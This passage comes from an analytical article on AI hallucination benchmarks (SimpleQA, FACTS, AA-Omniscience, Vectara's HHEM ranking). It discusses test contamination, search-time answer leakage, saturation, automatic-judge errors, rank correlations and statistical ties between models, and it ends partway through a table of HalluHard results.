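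Rewording test questions is a common way to check for leaks, but it works poorly for questions about facts. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded 1,129 SimpleQA questions and gave all the versions to 13 models. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and averaged 37.4% across all wordings. GPT-4o went from 19.8% to 17.4%. Individual answers were much less stable, and for GPT-3.5, the grade changed with the wording on about 40% of the questions.

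These changes go both ways, since a model that misses the original question sometimes answers a reworded version correctly. A small fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a leak. A steady score doesn't rule out a leak either, because a model that has learned a leaked fact may recall it under any wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reported a larger fall, averaging 7 points across six models, on 100 MMLU questions reworded to refer to things indirectly. But indirect questions may also be harder to understand.

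A better check for leaks is to ask about similar facts that aren't in the test. For example, SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. If a model knows those dates but not the dates for similar towns, it probably learned them from the test.

Testers can also write new questions after a model has finished training. The questions have to be about older facts, because a model without search has no information about later events. A closed-book test on recent news would mostly measure how up to date the training data was.

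### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 and put all the questions and answers online. The best model in its paper, o1-preview, got 42.7% right. Kalai and colleagues later measured 71% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because the answers are public, outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from broader knowledge and how much from training on the test's questions and answers.

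Gemini 3 Pro also did well on FACTS Parametric, where half the questions are private, so at least some of its knowledge is real. But Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the public and private halves. Its average of 76.4% could mean 76.4% on both or, at the extreme, 100% on the public half and 53% on the private one. Publishing the two scores separately would show whether the model does better on the public questions.

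In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) set out to repair the original SimpleQA test. They cut it to 1,000 questions and tracked how each step changed the F-score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
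| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the 1,000 hardest | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The new set has fewer errors and less repetition, but it does not solve the problem of leaks, because its questions come from the original public set and Google has published the new version too.

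Between the two sets, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 3.5 to 4.4 points, while o4-mini gained 2.9. When choosing which questions to keep, the researchers favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This lowers GPT-4o's score by design, and probably the scores of closely related Claude models too, so the losses aren't evidence of contamination.

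Haas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SimpleQA had quickly become an industry standard. Laboratories may since have stopped reporting it. OpenAI created the test, but the tables in its April 2026 launch post for GPT-5.5 included neither version. It is unclear how many other laboratories still report either one. Academic researchers still use the original, including Faghih and colleagues in July 2026.

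### Answers found during a search

A model with web search can find published answers during the test itself, even if it finished training before the test existed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem:

- The search results show the name of the benchmark or the number of a question.
- They include background on the question that narrows down the answer.
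- They include the question together with its answer, so the model only has to copy it.

Haas and colleagues found that models scored nearly 100% on SimpleQA Verified when they could use tools. Most of that is to be expected, since the answers are in encyclopedias and other reference works. But the dataset is also online, and the score alone doesn't show which pages the models used.

Among the three main rankings, this problem affects only FACTS, because AA-Omniscience and Vectara's test give models no search tool. Of the 1,884 questions in FACTS Search, 890 are public. One is the question about the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which add up to 5821. A model that searched for the whole question might find that number in a copy of the dataset without looking up any of the boxers. All models use the same search engine, so any of them could find the copy, but a model that tends to paste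 in the full question would benefit more. Cheng and colleagues describe no step that blocks pages containing the answers.

On the coding test FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis scores any attempt as zero if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution.

### Public and private questions on AA-Omniscience

Comparing scores on public and private questions is the clearest check for leaks in any of these rankings. If a laboratory trained on the public questions, its model should do better on those than on the private ones. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026, it compared the two scores for 86 models. The net scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

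This result rules out a widespread advantage on the public questions at launch, but there was little reason to expect one. Artificial Analysis had removed all 600 questions it published with the first version, so the new public set had only just appeared, and models that had finished training by then could not have learned from its publication. The comparison is most useful as a baseline, because it shows that the public and private questions are about equally hard. A gap in later models would therefore be a warning sign.

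Averages could still miss a single model with an inflated public score. If one model out of 86 gained 20 points on the public questions, the mean difference would move by only 0.23 points, and the correlation would barely change because the models' scores vary so widely. Artificial Analysis charts the public scores against the private ones, so readers can look for outliers, but small gaps could be due to chance. If the public set is a tenth of the total, as it was in the first version, it has 300 questions, and a typical model's net score on it has a standard error of about 5 points.

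A laboratory could also improve its score without using any of the test's questions. Artificial Analysis has published its method for writing questions, and the public examples show the format, so a developer could produce thousands of similar questions and train on them. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that paraphrased or identically structured material can also make scores less trustworthy. Its detector gives scores near 100% to datasets in a model's training data, but some datasets the model never saw reach 60% because the model trained on related text.

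Training of this kind is tuning to the test, and it would raise public and private scores equally, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Users who ask about law or medicine would benefit if the model learned new facts about those subjects, but not if it learned to decline only when a question resembles one from AA-Omniscience. Tune-before-test, the proposal to give every model the same practice before testing, addresses this kind of advantage.

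Private questions can leak too. To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to servers run by the laboratory or its cloud provider, and it sends them again for each new model and reasoning setting. A laboratory that kept the questions could look up the answers, even though Artificial Analysis never sends the answer key. Vectara's articles and the private half of FACTS have the same weakness. There is no evidence that any laboratory has exploited this, but comparing public and private scores would not reveal it, because the laboratory would have both sets of questions.

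### Rankings on newly written questions

Deniz and colleagues tested whether rankings hold on new questions. Their SSP-Bench, introduced in the previous section, generates questions on demand. For the hallucination part, a language model proposes topics, retrieves Wikipedia pages and writes questions with short answers from them. Automatic checks discard questions whose answers the page doesn't support. Three small models then attempt the rest, and their results steer the next round away from questions that are too easy or too hard. Eight rounds produced 2,708 candidates, from which the researchers selected 1,281 that were varied, unlike existing test questions and good at separating stronger models from weaker ones.

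They compared the resulting ranking with an older one that averages three public tests: SimpleQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The results table lists 24 models, but the comparison covers 190 pairs, the number 20 models would give. Of those pairs, 77.9% kept their order. Models moved by an average of 3.5 places and at most 9. The top four stayed the same.

Of those four, "GPT-5" was GPT-5 mini, "Gemini 3" was Gemini 3 Flash and "Claude-4.5" was Claude Haiku 4.5, none of them the flagship model that its label suggests. The fourth was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The other models included versions of Grok, DeepSeek-R1 and many openly available models, some with only a few billion parameters.

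Contamination probably explains little of the disagreement, although agreement on 77.9% of pairs may seem low when chance alone would give 50%. The table compares the rankings on each test using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The shares of pairs in the same order are calculated from τ and ignore ties.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
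|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA and the new questions | 0.70 | about 85% |
| TriviaQA and the new questions | 0.65 | about 83% |
| TruthfulQA and the new questions | 0.29 | about 64% |
| Separate runs of the new test | 0.74 | about 87% |

Much of the disagreement comes from TruthfulQA, which measures something different. SimpleQA's results matched those from the new questions almost as closely as separate runs of the new test matched each other. So although SimpleQA's answers had been public for more than a year, it ranked these models about as well as a fresh set of questions would have. Its scores could still be contaminated, because a leak that helped every model equally would raise all the scores without changing the order.

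Many of the changes in rank also came from tiny differences in score. The test accepts abstentions, so a model loses credit only for wrong answers. The seven models from 4th to 10th place scored between 90.7% and 91.0%, a range of about four questions, and GPT-4o kept 4th place only in a tie with two others. Google's Gemma 4 31B fell from 5th to 14th but finished just 2 points behind GPT-4o. Its fall could equally reflect training on the older tests or TruthfulQA's influence on the old ranking.

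The new questions were fairly easy, with an average score of 87%, and all came from Wikipedia, which most developers use for training. The result may not hold for specialist questions like those in AA-Omniscience.

### Saturation and replacement

A test can stop being useful even if none of its questions leak. It becomes saturated when most leading models do so well that their scores no longer separate them. Vectara gave saturation as a reason for replacing its dataset in November 2025, after nearly two years.

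The old test had 1,000 articles, so a hallucination rate of 1% had a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and models at 0.9% and 1.3% were practically tied. The new set has 7,731 articles, many of them longer and more difficult, and hallucination rates on it are much higher. At a rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.25 points, which is small compared with the differences between many models.

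Vectara changed the prompt at the same time as the articles, so a model's hallucination rate could rise from one version to the next even if the model stayed the same. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from longer texts, harder subjects or the new prompt. A chart that joined the old and new results would falsely show hallucination getting suddenly worse in late 2025.

AA-Omniscience had a similar break in October 2026. Artificial Analysis removed the published questions and saturated ones, corrected others and added new ones. Most models scored lower as a result. Suppose two models get 70 and 60 questions right out of 100, including the same 30 easy ones. Without those 30, their accuracies fall to 57% and 43%, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 14, even though neither model has changed.

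Even modest repairs to a test can affect scores. In the work on SimpleQA Verified, accepting a range for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points with the questions unchanged. By comparison, the model led GPT-5 by 3.3 points on the finished test.

Publishers can still compare older and newer models by running the older ones on the new version, as both Vectara and Artificial Analysis did. Artificial Analysis also charts each model's net score on the old and new versions together. Rerunning works only while the older models remain available, and Vectara left out those it thought few people still used. A publisher could also keep a continuous record by including some of the same private questions in every version and reporting the scores on them separately. The longer it kept those questions, though, the more often it would have to send them to the laboratories' servers.

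## Why do the rankings disagree?

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on some rankings and did badly on others. It led FACTS with a score of 68.8. It also led AA-Omniscience with a net score of 13, well ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. But on Vectara's new test it hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and did not make the list of the 25 best models. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 91% in March 2026, in the worst quarter of more than 200 entries.

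Most of the large disagreements between rankings occur because they measure different abilities. Rankings also disagree because their automatic judges make mistakes and because some gaps between models are too small to mean much.

### The same models on several rankings

The table below adds an academic ranking to the three main ones. *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) Business School, scored 37 models for factual accuracy and for faithfulness, then averaged the two scores. The models in the table date from 2025, when several rankings tested the same ones. The AA-Omniscience figures are from data that Jackson and colleagues listed in March 2026, and are for each model's highest reasoning setting. A dash means there is no exact or approximate figure to compare.

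| Model | AA-Omniscience net score | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | FACTS Score | Vectara hallucination rate | HKU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 91% | 68.8 | 13.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −14 | 87% | 62.1 | – | 71 |
| GPT-5 | −8 | 82% | 61.8 | above 10% | 86 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 64% | 53.6 | above 10% | 76 |
| o3 | −15 | 87% | 52.0 | – | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 | 60% | 51.3 | – | – |
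| GPT-4.1 | −36 | 80% | 50.5 | – | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −28 | 71% | 50.4 | – | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 51% | 49.4 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 47% | 49.1 | above 10% | – |
| o4-mini | −36 | 80% | 37.6 | – | 70 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how far two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

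A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores. A positive value always means that models that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other. FACTS and AA-Omniscience share 14 models with usable data, and HKU shares seven with each.

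| Measures compared | Models | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience accuracy | 14 | 0.78 |
| FACTS Score and AA-Omniscience net score | 14 | 0.50 |
| FACTS Grounding and AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 14 | −0.15 |
| FACTS Score and AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 14 | −0.63 |
| HKU score and AA-Omniscience net score | 7 | 0.82 |
| HKU score and FACTS Score | 7 | 0.68 |
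| HKU faithfulness and FACTS Grounding | 7 | −0.20 |

With 14 models, chance alone produces a correlation beyond 0.54 in either direction about one time in twenty. With seven models the threshold is 0.79, so the bottom three rows give only a rough indication.

AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric, the two tests of closed-book recall, give similar results when they use the same measure, even though different companies wrote the questions. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score on AA-Omniscience, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that it also led FACTS Parametric with 78.93%.

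The correlation of −0.63 means that models with higher FACTS Scores tended to have worse hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. FACTS gives no credit for declining to answer, and the most knowledgeable of these models also guessed the most. A buyer who used both columns to confirm a choice would usually find that different models scored well in each.

The table has too few exact Vectara figures to calculate a correlation. But all four models with a known Vectara result did badly on that test, and three of them were among the top four on FACTS.

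### Different abilities under one heading

FACTS gives 15 models the same four tests, which lets readers compare abilities without also comparing publishers. These correlations use the launch results from Cheng and colleagues.

| | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | – | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Multimodal | 0.54 | – | 0.54 | −0.10 |
| Parametric | 0.28 | 0.54 | – | 0.23 |
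| Search | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| FACTS Score | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

How well a model stays within a document barely predicts how well it answers with a search engine, and only weakly predicts how well it recalls facts. OpenAI's o3 was fourth on Parametric with 57.1% but second from last on Grounding with 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second on Grounding with 69.9% but only ninth on Parametric. Their FACTS Scores were nearly the same, at 52.0 and 50.4. Someone choosing between them by FACTS Score to answer questions about contracts would pick o3, which was accurate about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on that kind of task.

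The bottom row shows that the FACTS Score mostly follows recall, although all four tests have equal weight. Parametric scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, about 61 points, while Search scores span only 24 points. The test with the widest spread has the most influence on a plain average. Converting each test to ranks or to a common spread before averaging would prevent this.

Even within a single FACTS test, the choice of measure can decide which company comes first. On Multimodal, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on accuracy, which combines coverage of the essential facts with freedom from contradictions. Of these measures, the share of responses without a contradiction comes closest to measuring hallucination. GPT-5 mini leads on that share with 65.1%, followed by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is fifth with 58.8%. Google's models cover more of the facts, but OpenAI's make fewer contradictory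 statements.

The two halves of the Hong Kong ranking correlate more strongly, at 0.59 across its 37 models. HKU Business School concluded that models follow instructions well but tend to invent facts. For example, o3 scored 49 for factual accuracy and 100 for faithfulness.

That perfect score and o3's 36.2% on FACTS Grounding come from different tasks, and a model can be excellent at one and poor at the other. HKU's faithfulness score measures whether a model follows the user's instructions and stays consistent with the context, and it counts formatting errors and omitted requirements as failures. FACTS Grounding requires a long answer based on a supplied document, and one unsupported claim can make the whole answer fail.

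HKU's scale is also coarse. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of 4, as it would be on a test with 25 equally weighted items. If the test works that way, a score of 80 has a standard error of 8 points, and many of the gaps in that column are too small to distinguish from chance.

Rankings also depend on which subjects they test. When AA-Omniscience launched, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A different mix of subjects would have changed the order even with the same scoring rule.

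#### One name, several settings

The same name in two rankings can also refer to what are effectively different products. GPT-5.1 scored 12 points below GPT-5 on FACTS but 14 points above it on AA-Omniscience's net score, partly because GPT-5.1 declines more questions, which only AA-Omniscience rewards. Declining more questions does not explain why GPT-5.1 also trailed GPT-5 by 20 points on FACTS Grounding, where the answer is in the document provided.

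The reasoning setting might explain the disagreement. The AA-Omniscience result comes from GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort. With reasoning off, the same model had a hallucination rate of 90% and a net score of about −35, which is 41 points lower than at high effort. The FACTS table lists the model as "GPT 5.1" without giving a reasoning setting. If Google ran it with little or no reasoning, the two results are for different configurations of the model and don't contradict each other.

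The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 4.5. Using the non-reasoning figures for both models changes none of the four correlations between FACTS and AA-Omniscience by more than 0.07, so the general pattern holds, though a single model's position may change.

### Why reasoning models did worse on Vectara's summaries

Vectara found it notable that so many reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had hallucination rates above 10%. Vectara's blog index lists an earlier post on why the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than the older DeepSeek-V3.

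One possible explanation is that reasoning models work out what a passage implies and include the implication in their summaries. Vectara's prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, so such an addition could count as a hallucination even if it is true. Another possibility is that reasoning models write longer summaries, which give them more chances to make a mistake. The detector may also wrongly flag their style of writing.

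The best available test of the first explanation compares closely related models with and without reasoning. The Hong Kong ranking contains six such pairs.

| Model | Faithfulness without reasoning | Faithfulness with reasoning | Factual accuracy without reasoning | Factual accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 96 | 92 | 64 | 73 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 88 | 84 | 57 | 60 |
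| Qwen 3 | 76 | 76 | 51 | 55 |
| Grok 3 | 84 | 76 | 36 | 29 |
| SenseChat V6 | 76 | 64 | 41 | 37 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80 | 68 | 49 | 52 |

Faithfulness fell in five of the six pairs and rose in none, while factual accuracy rose in four. If reasoning had no effect on faithfulness, all five changes would be falls about 3% of the time. So reasoning does seem to reduce faithfulness somewhat, even on a test that uses neither Vectara's articles nor its detector. HKU Business School concluded that reasoning models are better at avoiding hallucinations, but the reasoning version had the lower overall score in four of these six pairs.

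Summary length is unlikely to explain much. Suppose each claim has the same small chance of being unsupported, whichever model wrote it. For length alone to raise the hallucination rate from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% to Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need to contain more than four times as many claims. The prompt limits both models to a fifth of the article's length.

Reasoning models do not rank at the bottom as a group on other faithfulness tests. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took three of the top four places, while two other reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, took the last two. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, was 12th of 15. Several reasoning models also did better than most of the others when scored by a different judge developed at Vectara, described below.

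It is therefore plausible that reasoning makes models slightly less faithful, but the effect looks too small to explain why the leader of FACTS is outside Vectara's top 25. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between the tasks. In FACTS Grounding, a model has to find what a user needs in a document, and reasoning should help with that. Vectara's task is to restate a document briefly without making inferences, so reasoning is less useful there and could do harm. The detector may also add to the gap.

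### Errors by automatic judges

Vectara's detector, HHEM, can fail by missing a hallucination or by flagging a sound summary. If h is the true share of faulty summaries, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

A detector with a low s or a high f still ranks models correctly if both values are the same for every model, but it can misrank them if the values differ. Suppose two models each write 12 faulty summaries per 100, and the detector raises no false alarms. If it catches a quarter of one model's errors and half of the other's, the measured rates would be 3% and 6%, and the model with the more obvious mistakes would appear to hallucinate twice as often.

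Vectara has said that an upgraded version of its detector, HHEM, beat GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations, but both models are old. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a March 2026 result in which every answer that Vectara's detector flagged was faulty, but it caught only 26.9% of the faulty answers. If the same held for Vectara's own test, the true rates would be about 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. It may well not hold, since the page does not give the detector's version and the test used different texts. Still, the result suggests that a low rate on Vectara's ranking may partly reflect errors the detector missed.

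Vectara's own researchers acknowledge the problem. Vectara says newer research, including FaithBench, a collection of summaries in which people have marked the hallucinations, prompted it to replace its old test. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the HHEM-based ranking and an alternative, FaithJudge, which the team developed because of the limits of existing detectors. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of hallucinations that people have marked before it judges a new response. The examples help it recognise the mistakes that models tend to make with a particular source text. Tamber and colleagues report that this substantially improves automatic evaluation.

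The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists results for 12 models on summarizing, answering questions and turning data into text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rates, at 6.3% and 6.7%, followed by an updated DeepSeek-R1 at 9.8%. GPT-4o's rate was 15.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 16.1%. The two Gemini models also ranked highest on Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, and their low rates on FaithJudge make it less likely that they led Google's benchmark because of its choice of questions or judges.

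Tamber and colleagues presented FaithJudge in November 2025, the same month Vectara launched its new ranking, but the ranking uses HHEM. One likely reason is that FaithJudge depends on human labels, so Vectara would need people to mark errors in summaries of many of its 7,731 articles.

#### The judges in FACTS

Cheng and colleagues compared the automatic judge for the FACTS image test with human raters. They report macro F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on "yes" and "no" verdicts, where 100 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 72.3 when assessing whether a response covered the essential facts and 78.2 when assessing whether it was free of contradictions.

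Their detailed figures show that the judge is stricter than human raters. When it reported a contradiction, human raters agreed only 63% of the time. It also marked as incomplete 36% of the responses that people considered complete. The published precision and recall imply that people found about 56% of the responses complete and about 72% free of contradictions, compared with about 44% and 65% for the judge.

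The image scores are therefore probably too low. This doesn't affect the order if the judge is equally strict with every model, but the top three models on this test are less than 3 points apart, so the order could change if the judge is stricter with one company's phrasing.

#### A judge's instructions can change the result

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show how much depends on what a judge thinks it is looking for. They took 300 questions from three public tests and collected an answer to each from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One person labelled all 900 answers as factually correct or not, and a second labelled 300 of them. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.81. (This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

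Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. One instruction was to look for anything the short reference answer did not support, and another was to look for contradictions and false claims. The two differ when a correct answer adds a true detail. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, on the Seine", the river counts as a hallucination only under the first instruction.

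The table shows the share of answers that each judge marked as hallucinated, calculated from the error counts.

| Judge | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, looking for unsupported content | 79% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, looking for false content | 38% | 47% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looking for unsupported content | 45% | 48% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, looking for false content | 33% | 47% | 45% |
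| Llama-3-8B, looking for false content | 22% | 21% | 13% |

The strong judges ranked the three models in the same order as the human did, but the hallucination rates they reported varied widely. With the first instruction, GPT-5.4 marked nearly every Mistral answer as a hallucination, and its agreement with the human labels (κ) was 0.02. With the second instruction, κ rose to 0.62. The change affected Claude Opus 4.7 far less, so capability alone did not determine how a judge applied an ambiguous instruction.

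The weaker judges changed the order. Qwen2.5-7B swapped Llama and Mistral, and Llama-3-8B ranked Mistral first, although the human had found it the worst of the three.

Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the extra details caused the judge's false alarms. Removing those details from the answers cut the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also varied the length and structure of the instructions separately from the definition of hallucination, and only the definition mattered. The answers they tested came from small, older models, and one annotator's labels served as the truth, so the exact rates won't carry over to other tests.

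This mistake is less likely in the public rankings. Vectara's test is meant to count unsupported content, and AA-Omniscience tells models to give only the answer, which leaves little room for added details. But the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published with the first version of AA-Omniscience contain some odd examples. The judge should mark "100.2 million" correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" only partially correct when the reference is "28". A height of 1.75 metres counts as correct when the reference is 1.73. Such cases are probably too rare to change the order of the leading models, though they can shift totals.

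Changes in grading shift total scores. When Artificial Analysis upgraded the judges for several tests in its Intelligence Index in August 2026, scores rose slightly, but the order of the models stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Prompts, samples and ties

The wording of a question can change a model's answer, which could affect the model's ranking. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, using eight multiple-choice tests and 16 models. They varied the format of each question, for instance by shuffling the options, and recorded the share of questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. They call this share "ambiguity" and the wider phenomenon "prompt multiplicity".

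GPT-NeoX-20B got 29.0% right on Med-HALT, a medical test. Its accuracy varied by only about 0.4 points between formats, but its choice changed on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA its ambiguity was 23%. The totals stay steady because about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded SimpleQA.

Question format barely changes models' total scores, so it has little effect on their ranking. It matters more to users, who ask a question in one form and may get a wrong answer that another form would have avoided. Ganesh and colleagues found that models with 25–30% accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT were consistently right on only 15–20% of the questions. The models they tested are old, and many were close to guessing on Med-HALT, so stronger models are probably more consistent.

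Instructions about when to answer, by contrast, push all the answers in one direction. Moon's models declined to answer far more often when one added line offered them the option. If a ranking's prompt lacked AA-Omniscience's advice to admit ignorance, the same models would get different totals and probably rank in a different order.

#### Which neighbouring ranks are ties

Every score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Cheng and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals for the four FACTS tests but not for the FACTS Score. If the errors on the four tests are independent, the margin for the average is the square root of the sum of the four squared margins, divided by four. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that gives

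√(2.0² + 3.6² + 2.0² + 2.0²) / 4 ≈ 1.25

The other models have similar margins, and the margin for the difference between two models is about 1.7 points. By this standard, 9 of the 14 pairs of neighbouring models in the FACTS table are tied.

| Ranks | Models | FACTS Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 |
| 2–3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | 62.1, 61.8 |
| 4–10 | Grok 4, o3, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6 to 49.1 |
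| 11–12 | Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5 mini | 46.5, 45.9 |
| 13 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.8 |
| 14–15 | o4-mini, Grok 4 Fast | 37.6, 36.0 |

Each model ranked 4th to 10th is tied with its neighbours, although Grok 4 is clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty in the gaps between models, because all the models answer the same questions and a hard set lowers every model's score. A publisher with the individual answers could compare models question by question and separate some of the tied pairs.

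AA-Omniscience has similar margins of error. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranked second with a net score of 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third with 14. With 6,000 questions, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.3 points, so they were statistically tied. On the current set of 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its three highest effort settings with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. These scores differ by at most 3 points, which is within the margin of about 3.4.

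Running the same questions again produces much less variation. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for a sample of models and found a standard deviation of at most half a point on the published scale, so larger changes must have another cause. For example, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Grok 4 rose from 39% at launch to about 41% four months later. Because the models come from different companies, regrading or corrected questions would be a better explanation than chance.

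Short tests are much less dependable. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test that scores both creativity and hallucination. They estimated its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. For a version with 80 items, reliability was 0.57 for the order of the models and 0.25 for their absolute scores. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, the test would need about 550 similar items to raise the first figure to 0.9.

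Sampling error can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro has a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Vectara's ranking. Vectara uses 7,731 articles, so the margin of error is only 0.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 13.6% and 0.4 points for Flash-Lite's 3.3%.

### The 0% entry for Claude 4.1 Opus

Some disagreements come from simple data errors. The AA-Omniscience page of March 2026 listed hallucination rates of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, although neither model appears in the data behind its charts. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate well above zero in the launch results.

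The model had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, so it must have answered about 31% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are 49% of the 64% of questions it did not get right. The launch post from Jackson and colleagues gives this rate as 48%, which matches, allowing for rounding.

The zero also contradicts the rest of the March page. A model that answered 36% of the questions correctly and none incorrectly would have had a net score of 36 and led the ranking, but the page listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. Artificial Analysis no longer listed the zeros by the time GPT-5.5 appeared on the page.

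The mistake ranked two models with no data above Claude 4.5 Haiku, which actually led in March with 25%. Anyone who copied the summary at the top of the page into a purchasing document would have recommended a model that guessed on about half the questions it could not answer.

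## Does a high rank mean fewer errors in use?

Jackson and colleagues recommend AA-Omniscience to users choosing a model for a particular field. This assumes that a model with a better score will make fewer mistakes in that field's work. A direct test would give a group of ranked models the same real tasks, have reviewers count the errors without knowing which model made them, and compare the counts with the ranks. None of the tests described below did this, but readers can compare their results with the rankings. The comparisons suggest that a high rank is a weak guide to errors on a different kind of task. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience can even be lower for the model that makes more errors.

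### Long answers with citations

Models tested on AA-Omniscience must give only a short answer, but people often want an explanation with sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests for such explanations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court would admit testimony about a defendant's travel plans. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims.

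An automatic judge extracts individual claims from the answers on law, research and medicine. It checks whether each cited source exists and supports the claim, reading the full text where it can. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. A programming answer counts as a hallucination if it tells the user to install, import or call something that does not exist.

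To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions from each of the first three subjects, plus all 200 on programming. The table shows the percentage of claims (for programming, the percentage of answers) that the judge marked as hallucinated.

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
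| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
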